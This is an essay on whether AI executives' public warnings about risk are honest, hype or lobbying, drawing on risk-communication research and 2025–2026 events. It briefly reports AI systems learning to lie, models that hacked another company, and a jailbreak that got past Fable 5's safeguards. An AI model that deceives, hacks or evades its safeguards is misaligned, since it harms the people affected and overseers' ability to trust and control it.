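Opponents blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures that Axios quoted. In Missouri, a $6 billion project failed after voters removed half the city council over it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that several AI chief executives privately admitted they were nervous about a national "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. An NBC News poll found that only 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively.

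These harms to the industry are real, but the warnings may have caused only some of them. Walker lists high energy consumption among the public's complaints about AI. A resident who expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill can oppose it without having heard a warning about extinction.

Huang said pessimism was also "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer." Gizmodo, which quoted him, objected that he had not explained how more investment would reduce the risks. Pessimism does not appear to have deterred investment. Meta alone projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for 2026, and Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI's risks, raised $30 billion in February.

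The most serious harm from public hostility would fall on people outside the industry. If hostility delayed a useful medicine by two years, some patients would die who could have lived, and nobody could identify them, as with the cancer victims in Hansson's example. This is a good moral reason not to frighten people needlessly. Its strength depends on how likely the medicine is, and that forecast also comes from people with a commercial interest.

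### What executives are in a position to know

Andreessen denied that the people predicting disaster have "secret knowledge" that would justify their extreme views. Even if he is right, the duty to disclose test results is no weaker, because a company can know how its model behaved in a test without knowing how it will affect society.

Developers' past forecasts suggest that they predict the technology better than its effects. In May 2026, Sam Altman said that he and his executives had been "roughly right" about the technology since launching ChatGPT in 2022, but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026).

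Amodei's record is similar. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged that this was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses AI was writing about 20 to 40 per cent. Amodei was close to right about what the tools could do but overestimated how fast others would adopt them.

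An executive with this kind of record should speak firmly about his own company's tests and cautiously about employment in 2030. Optimists should be just as cautious. Andreessen wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will," which is a more confident claim about the distant future than most of the warnings he was attacking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer to this caution in July 2026, when he wrote that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen and that experts disagree. In the same document, he proposed a new standards body to test frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. A company can therefore admit uncertainty about the future without being reassuring.

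### Hiding, correcting and delivering

Advice to "communicate better" can mean that a company should hide a risk, correct an exaggeration or deliver benefits that people can see. Of these, only hiding a risk conflicts with honesty. Critics of the communications view tend to interpret the advice that way, though its supporters usually mean one of the other two.

None of the advocates above recommends hiding risks, whether by keeping quiet about a failed test or by wording the result so that nobody will notice it. Walker writes that companies "obviously" should not suppress the dangers of their products and objects only to the "ratio" of bad news to good. In practice, adjusting the ratio can lead to hiding risks. An executive who resolves to mention one danger for every five benefits will have to leave some dangers out, and may omit the worst ones.

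Fortune gave a milder version of the advice in August. It argued that Amodei makes the whole industry seem unsafe by constantly associating Anthropic with "safety," a word that airlines learned to keep out of their advertising. A company could drop the word from its advertisements without concealing anything.

Correcting an exaggeration makes the public better informed. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said that AI would fully automate the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in June he said he expected AI to help such workers complete tasks rather than replace them. If the later statement is closer to the truth, anyone who believed the earlier one gained from hearing it. A company can still mislead people with accurate corrections if it corrects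 only the mistakes that frighten customers and ignores those that make the company look good.

Delivering benefits hardly counts as communication, and Baker's side and Amodei largely agree on this. When Amodei wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work and an advertisement would not, he was recommending that the industry deliver a benefit. Axios found executives who want to sound more positive "lost and divided" over how to give a more uplifting message until AI does something beyond writing code or threatening to take people's jobs. Better advertising cannot solve that problem, because the industry does not yet have enough benefits to advertise.

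### The forecast about office jobs

Amodei's prediction about employment is the best test case for the charge of exaggeration. In May 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this, and said that the technology's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming."

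The word "could" in Amodei's forecast allows for the jobs surviving, and five years is a long time. But he also told Axios that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen," which sounds like a prediction he was sure of. He gave no probability in the published interview, so readers could not tell whether he thought the losses were likely or only possible.

Others then made the forecast more alarming. A year later, Mousicos described it as a prediction that AI could wipe out "all white-collar jobs," which doubled the share and dropped the restriction to entry-level work. Amodei can fairly cite this as the kind of distortion he complains about. Baker could reply that a chief executive who offers such a stark number should expect people to repeat it carelessly.

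Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis, also speaking there, partly agreed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026), he said that AI might reduce entry-level jobs and internships that year and that he was already noticing this at DeepMind.

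In a later interview with WIRED, quoted in PC Gamer's *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive*, Hassabis said he had "no idea" why people spoke "with certainty" about the end of software engineering as a career. The published remark named no one, but it fits Suleyman's February statement better than a forecast containing the word "could." Hassabis added that companies planning to replace their engineers showed "a lack of imagination," and that his own company would use more productive engineers to do more work.

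By May 2026 Amodei was emphasising something similar. At an event for the financial industry, he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes lawyers cheaper, people may buy so much more legal help that the number of lawyers grows. Amodei said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, a worker can spend all her time on the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive.

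Amodei did not withdraw the warning. He said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that the comforting theory depends on workers having time to retrain. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei may have softened his tone because pessimism had become bad for a company that was suing the Pentagon and dealing with difficult regulators, rather than because of new evidence. Later that month, his co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was still "a real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale.

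Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Reuters noted that he cited no employment figures.

The figures available that month were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Meta had dismissed nearly 8,000 employees and that Coinbase, Shopify and others had linked restructuring to AI. These announcements are weak evidence, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Stanford researchers, by contrast, found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had grown by more than 18 per cent in a year, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3 per cent.

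These numbers are evidence against a general collapse of office work by mid-2026, but they do not show whether Amodei's forecast is right. He was talking about people at the start of their careers, and an overall count of openings does not separate them from experienced engineers. Mousicos mentions some evidence that AI has already affected entry-level work. The five years in Amodei's forecast also do not end until May 2030.

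### The danger of a false alarm

Amodei told Axios that workers are "already a little bit better off" if someone successfully warns them. This is true only if the warning is roughly right, so the risk of a false alarm is the best argument for Baker's side. The same article advised telling people in vulnerable jobs to reconsider their career paths immediately. A student who read it in 2025 might have given up computer science for a subject she liked less. If demand for engineers keeps growing, an honest warning will have harmed one of the people it was meant to protect.

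A simple calculation shows when a warning is worth that risk. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, *B* the harm that preparing prevents if it is right, and *C* the harm that preparing causes if it is wrong. The warning does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If preparing would prevent nine times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, even a forecast with slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth announcing.

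Most warnings that follow this rule about disasters of that kind will turn out to be wrong, but it will still have been right to give them. Altman made roughly this defence, saying that he had seen "a real risk" that people should talk about and that "it still may" happen.

But the calculation also supports some of Baker's complaints. *C* has to include the credibility the speaker loses with each false alarm. The audience also needs to know *p*, because a student who hears of a 15 per cent chance of mass unemployment might learn an extra skill, while one who hears that the jobs are about to disappear might abandon her degree. Baker's side can therefore reasonably ask for probabilities, reasons and prompt corrections. It has a weaker case for asking executives to keep quiet until they are certain, since by then preparing would have lost most of its value.

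### What risk communicators learned

People complained that the public feared technology irrationally long before chatbots existed. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports that public fears puzzled industrialists and regulators in the 1980s, and that some observers thought the demand for a "zero-risk society" threatened the nation's political and economic stability. Risk communication specialists spent the following years trying to reassure people, and many concluded that finding the right message was not enough.

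Fischhoff described this process in Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*. He lists seven strategies that companies and agencies tend to adopt in turn, each in the belief that it is "all we have to do":

1. Get the numbers right.
2. Tell people the numbers.
3. Explain what the numbers mean.
4. Show people that they have accepted similar risks before.
5. Show them that the technology is a good deal for them.
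6. Treat them nicely.
7. Make them partners.

Each strategy adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. Engineers who focus on getting the numbers right often see no need to talk to anyone, and that may work for years. But if the risk later becomes controversial, their silence looks suspicious. Releasing the raw numbers can then make things worse, because people who cannot understand them may suspect the company of being obscure on purpose. OpenAI's long system card for GPT-4 was open to that suspicion.

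Explaining the numbers requires choosing the ones that matter. Fischhoff cites a study of carotid artery surgery in which only a few of the many possible side effects would affect a patient's decision. He thinks doctors should hide nothing but should above all make sure patients understand those few. This is an honest way to give risks their due proportion, because the emphasis depends on the audience's decisions rather than the seller's need for goodwill.

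Comparisons with familiar risks are less promising. Fischhoff quotes a well-known guide to such comparisons that repeatedly warned users, in capital letters, that making them could severely damage their credibility. A small risk does not become acceptable because people take bigger ones for other reasons. He also found little evidence that people who reject small risks demand zero risk. They may see no benefit in accepting those risks.

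Walker's advice to lead with wonder resembles trying to show people that the technology is a good deal for them. Fischhoff agrees that people need information about benefits, but he thinks a company that promises a good deal has to provide one. It must acknowledge the public's right to compensation for risk, perhaps through jobs or lower taxes, and it may have to redesign the technology until everyone exposed to the risk gets an acceptable deal. If it cannot offer one, he warns, its message will be disheartening and perhaps embarrassing.

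Partnership gives the public some influence over the decision. *Risk communication* (2001) reports that Americans were mostly content to leave environmental policy to the authorities in the 1970s, but became outraged in the 1980s when they felt excluded. A company building a data centre would treat residents as partners if it consulted them about the site and the power supply while it could still change both, rather than starting a campaign after buying the land, when it could only explain its decision.

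Fischhoff calls his history speculative and notes that nobody had systematically documented how the field developed. It is an experienced researcher's judgement, and he had not tested the strategies against each other in an experiment. But he helped create the psychometric studies that support the communications view, and he did not conclude from them that people need calming down.

### Worry and ignorance

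Those who call public worry a communications problem often assume that people worry because they lack information. Sociologists call this the deficit model. Its best-known critic is the British sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

After rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on to the Cumbrian hills, the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists at first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium kept passing into the grass, and the restrictions continued for years. The farmers also watched the scientists plan experiments without asking how sheep graze on open hillsides. Wynne argued that the farmers lost trust in the experts because of their conduct, including their false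 confidence and unwillingness to listen, and not because the farmers had misunderstood the science.

Wynne's argument also applies to AI. A person who distrusts a developer's assurances may know little about neural networks but a lot about how technology companies have treated her. Teaching her more about neural networks would not answer her objection. Amodei makes a similar diagnosis when he describes a "crisis of trust", although he is one of the people she might distrust.

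The psychometric studies also count against treating public worry as ignorance. Fischhoff reports that ordinary people and experts may agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. This may be because ordinary people give more weight to the potential for catastrophe. Scientists can estimate the size of a possible catastrophe, but he calls the weight it should get "a matter of public policy." A voter who worries more about a small chance that everyone dies than about a larger number of ordinary accidents is not making a factual mistake.

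Worried people are sometimes misinformed. Anyone who thinks Amodei predicted the end of all white-collar jobs is wrong, and a company that corrects them does them a service. Wynne's criticism allows for such corrections, but it rules out assuming, before listening to people, that a correction is what they need.

### A test for reassurance

One way to judge whether a company's reassurance is honest is to ask whether its message would change if the worry were justified. For example, a developer's statement that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen gives the public some information about the danger only if the developer would have said something different had the tests gone badly.

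Most advertising about benefits fails this test, since a company can run a film about cancer detection whether its models are safe or dangerous. Such a film can be honest, but a company misleads people if it offers the film as an answer to a question about risk.

Altman's comments on jobs are better. He said what he had expected, admitted that events had turned out differently, and acknowledged that job losses might still come. But he gave no employment figures, so nobody could tell how far the evidence had changed his mind and how far OpenAI's planned stock-market listing had. Andreessen's "never will" fails because no rise in unemployment could contradict it. He asked the people who fear extinction, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and he should answer the same question about his own jobs forecast.

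Companies that issue warnings should have to pass the equivalent test by showing that they would worry less if the evidence improved. Anthropic, for example, could name a level of employment among recent graduates that would lead it to withdraw its jobs forecast, and a date by which it would check.

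## The view that the warnings are themselves marketing

Critics who call the warnings marketing make three different charges. The first is hype, meaning that a product sounds more powerful to investors and customers when its maker calls it dangerous. The second is capture, meaning that frightened politicians will write rules that suit the leading companies. The third is distraction, meaning that talk of a distant catastrophe draws people's limited attention away from the harm AI does now. Many critics make all three charges, but each concerns a different audience and needs its own evidence.

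### Hype

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Anything capable of that, he writes, can surely "handle some work emails on your behalf." Stories told by people outside the companies can serve the same purpose. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the writer Yuval Noah Harari telling leaders at Davos that AI systems have learned to lie, and calls such accounts "the best advertising money can't buy."

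If fear sold AI to everyone, companies would use it in their commercials. Serazio has studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Axios's explanation is that talk of danger implies only a few companies can build the technology safely, which helps them raise money and win large business customers but frightens consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the warnings were part fundraising, part self-justification and "probably a little part ego, too."

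Anthropic has nevertheless used fear in a commercial. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described an ad the company ran in July during a World Cup quarter-final. It opened with a burning house. A voice asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cut to a cemetery, followed by a tagline about "hope in hard questions." Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

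The phrase "fear-based marketing" fits this commercial exactly, because Anthropic paid to broadcast the fears. But the commercial focused more on presenting Anthropic as responsible than on presenting Claude as powerful. It gave people who were already worried about AI a reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

The computer scientist Cal Newport wants companies to stop this kind of talk, which he calls "doom trolling." His *Dear AI Companies* asks them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explain what their tools are good for and affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. But hardly anyone accuses them of intending it. The warnings are about accidents and misuse, and a company that believed in those dangers could not honestly dismiss them by describing its intentions.

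### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was then one of the research leaders, announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs of English. It said it would hold back the full version because people might misuse it. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model that November. According to a column in The Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, "nothing happened" after the release except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building.

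The outcome suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2. It is weaker evidence of the company's motives, since a cautious company and a publicity-seeking one could both have released the model in stages. Outsiders also could not check the warning in February, because OpenAI was guessing how other people would use the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and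 that the restriction "sounds necessary to me."

The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed. In an interview he posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (Schneier, 2026), he said many smaller models were just as capable. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was. But the public would then have more reason to worry, because criminals could get the same help from models that Anthropic does not control.

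Later that month, on the *Core Memory* podcast, Altman accused Anthropic of promoting the model through fear, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a fuller report in Romanian, says he compared this to a company announcing that it had built a bomb, had been about to drop it, and would sell a shelter for $100 million to customers of its choosing. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify this.

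In the same interview, Altman accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate. He also said some very dangerous models would need to be released differently, though OpenAI would lean towards wide access.

On May 7, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening a limited preview of a security tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only defenders of critical infrastructure whom OpenAI had vetted could apply for the highest level of access, which came with fewer guardrails. OpenAI already offered the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public. But both companies were now offering a powerful hacking tool to defenders they had chosen, so any charge that Anthropic was selling bomb shelters would also apply to OpenAI.

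OpenAI's decision is also evidence that the danger was real. It had much to gain from showing that Mythos was nothing special, yet it restricted a tool that a source told Axios had roughly the same abilities. Axios also reported that Mythos narrowly beat GPT-5.5 on a major test. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous more than they support any suggestion that only Anthropic could have built it.

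### Two versions of the capture charge

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear to win strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, thinks AI companies use fear to avoid such rules.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that by talking about extinction, AI executives made existing problems seem small and presented themselves as the only people able to control their creations. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other problems that researchers had already documented, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,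 repeated the words of the joint statement on extinction and then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

*The dangers of AI*, a TechHQ polemic from around the time of the 2023 British AI safety summit, similarly suggested that OpenAI had set up a team to study catastrophic risks partly to keep governments from taking the power to shut development down.

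Sacks would expect Anthropic to lobby for demanding laws, while Kayser-Bril would expect it to lobby for voluntary promises. A critic who switches between the two versions can find the company guilty whatever it lobbies for. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 counts against Kayser-Bril's version, because that law binds large developers, including Anthropic. That support fits Sacks's version better, except that the law exempts small companies.

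Kayser-Bril's chronology is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings weakened the Act. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. ChatGPT appeared between those documents and von der Leyen's speech, and it could have changed officials' minds without lobbying. The open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, is better evidence of insincerity. He writes that none of the executives who signed it "abided by the plan."

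He calls the strategy radically new because tobacco companies questioned the evidence against their products and the nuclear industry played down its risks. But if companies facing regulation normally deny that their products are harmful, a company that warns of harm may be doing so because it believes the warning.

Scaring politicians is also a risky way to get light regulation. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* described the reaction in Washington after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first." Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses the race with China, said the technology needed guardrails.

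### Testing the distraction charge

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known critics who say the warnings are a distraction. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, whose publisher describes fears of all-powerful AI as symptoms of corporate hype. The publisher says companies use this hype to justify data theft and the replacement of meaningful work, while unreliable AI products spread through healthcare, education and policing. In May 2026 Bender spoke to the BBC for Thomas Germain's article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power." She said the companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the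 exploitation of workers.

People with no AI product to sell or attack have made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how society assesses extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether doomsday stories make people care less about present harm. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

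The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate problems caused by AI, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the experiments, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

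The doomsday headlines made participants more worried about existential harm from AI, raising their ratings of its capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. If the distraction charge were right, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen.

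One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.051. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

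These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightened readers forget about deepfakes and lost jobs. But the participants read only five headlines and did not have to choose between the problems, as a legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget does. Kayser-Bril's accusation is mainly about politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave questions open about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

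The evidence on institutions is thinner, but most of it supports the same conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it "largely unsupported." It reports that attention to AI's immediate problems has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and has sometimes grown. Axios observed that until September 2026 much of the American backlash was about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, even though the heads of three laboratories had warned of extinction more than three years earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders has addressed both kinds of risk, proposing a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

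### What a sincere company would pay

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether executives believe their own warnings, but they can look for costly signals, meaning sacrifices that an insincere executive would not make.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company *c* in lost sales and delay, and brings it *b* in publicity and goodwill. A company that cares only about profit will take the measure when *b* is greater than *c*. A company that also cares about the danger puts an extra value *s* on reducing it, and will take the measure when *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. Taking the measure therefore shows sincerity only when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *s*. If the publicity and goodwill alone are worth more than the measure costs, both kinds of company will take it, and outsiders can't tell from it which kind a company is.

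By this standard, a speech about extinction is weak evidence because the speaker gives up little by making it. Withholding Mythos cost more, since Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model. But Anthropic also received worldwide attention and a working relationship with some of the richest companies in the world. The sacrifice was also short. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic described the model as similar to Mythos Preview in capabilities, but with strict safeguards. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether two months of lost sales cost the company more than it gained.

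OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Its models had just hacked another company, and even a cynical management would have wanted to show that it was doing something.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon cost it more. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?*, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* explains that this barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products, though a judge later ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce the directive. A company that cared only about revenue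 would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic's executives could have refused them without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

A warning from an employee who has resigned can be stronger evidence of sincere concern than one from the employer. If Coxon's warning made Anthropic's technology sound powerful, the benefit went to the company he had just left. He wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that it worked as marketing anyway, "intentional or not," and so largely drops the accusation of insincerity.

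### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. TechCrunch presented the episode as Anthropic's warnings backfiring. Officials may believe a company that repeatedly tells them its models are dangerous.

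If that is what happened, the charge of hype looks less plausible, because warnings that can lose a company its main product are poor advertising. But the order had other possible causes. The Center for AI Safety says the order reportedly followed warnings from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). The administration had also been in dispute with Anthropic for months. OpenAI soon faced a restriction too, although Altman had mocked Anthropic's warnings. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 approved organisations at the government's request. Officials may have been reacting to what the models could do, regardless of what their makers said about them.

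Anthropic also did not choose the suspension, so the resulting loss is not evidence of its motives. Its choices before and after the order are more informative. Before the order, it decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it said had "real costs" with customers. It also said publicly at the launch that someone would probably find a way to bypass the safeguards broadly one day. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to volunteer that.

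After the order, Anthropic tried to reassure people by saying that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. In April, when explaining why customers could not have Mythos, Anthropic had emphasised how exceptional the model was. The two statements are consistent, because a model can have exceptional abilities that a particular jailbreak fails to unlock, but each time the company emphasised the facts that supported its position.

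Even under pressure, Anthropic repeated in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. By July, paying subscribers could use Fable 5 again.

### The dropped pledge and the softer tone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

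Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause, made while it was competing closely with OpenAI and Google, is the most damaging evidence against its sincerity. The pledge had seemed sincere because a pause would be extremely expensive, but a company bears that expense only if it keeps the pledge.

Anthropic can defend the change without admitting insincerity. According to Axios, Amodei believes the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. On that view, a pause that lets a careless rival take the lead makes everyone less safe. But the same view would excuse almost any decision to continue, and a company that cared only about winning would give the same explanation. The change also makes Anthropic's remaining promises less valuable to the public, since the company has shown that it may rewrite them.

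Critics also point to the milder tone that Amodei and Altman adopted on jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion at a listing in October. She observed that this valuation depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in future. Amodei cited his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how AI could improve the world, as evidence that he had been balanced all along.

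The timing is suspicious, but it fits badly with the charge of hype. If frightening people raised the value of AI companies, their chief executives should have sounded more alarming before selling shares. A critic can reply that venture capitalists and corporate customers like to hear about dangerous power, while ordinary shareholders and voters do not. That is possible, and it agrees with what Axios wrote about the different audiences, but it makes the charge harder to test because both stronger and milder warnings would count as marketing.

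The warnings Amodei softened were mostly about employment, where events had given him some reason to change his mind. In September, with the listing expected within weeks, he still told CBS that the industry had lied to people about the risks.

### Why motive does not settle the matter

A warning can be both sincere and profitable. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak wants the job, but he may also be right. Frontier developers are likely to attract people in the same position. Someone who expects AI to be weak has little reason to found a company to build it, while someone who expects it to transform the world may conclude that it is both dangerous and worth a fortune. Investors then give the most money to the founders who expect the most from the technology. As a result, even if all the industry's leaders are sincere, their frightening predictions help them raise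 money.

That process also gives outsiders a reason to discount what the leaders say. A warning that a company would issue whether or not the danger was real is evidence of neither danger nor safety. The homeowner who distrusts the roofer still doesn't know whether her roof is sound, and she has to look in the attic or ask someone who isn't selling roofs.

Some AI researchers are also worried. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, co-wrote a 2023 policy paper that said governments must be able to halt the development of exceptionally powerful models. Neither was running a frontier developer. They may still be wrong, as LeCun believes, but the theory that the warnings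 are marketing does not explain why they share the developers' concerns.

If the public ignored the companies altogether, it would also lose what their staff learn from unreleased models. People can use that information without trusting the companies' motives, as long as someone else can check it. When Anthropic said that Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system, the makers of those systems could check their code for the flaws.

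## The view that telling the public is not enough

Some critics of frontier AI developers agree that the companies should tell the truth about the dangers, but deny that this makes it acceptable to build the technology. By the same reasoning, a driver who tells everyone on the street that his brakes may fail is being candid, but that does not give him the right to drive. If he then hits someone, the warning makes his conduct look worse, because it shows he knew the danger.

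A warning can make a risk acceptable when the person who hears it is free to refuse the risk. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who knows the odds and agrees. The public has no such choice about whether a company trains its next model. Governments could stop the training, so a warning that reaches legislators is more useful than one that reaches only customers. Until governments act, though, the company is creating the danger. Axios wrote that the "obvious response" of Americans who hear that AI could soon become far more powerful is to ask, "Then why are you racing to build it?"

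### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the post, in which he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," meaning AI that far surpasses people and builds its own successors. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

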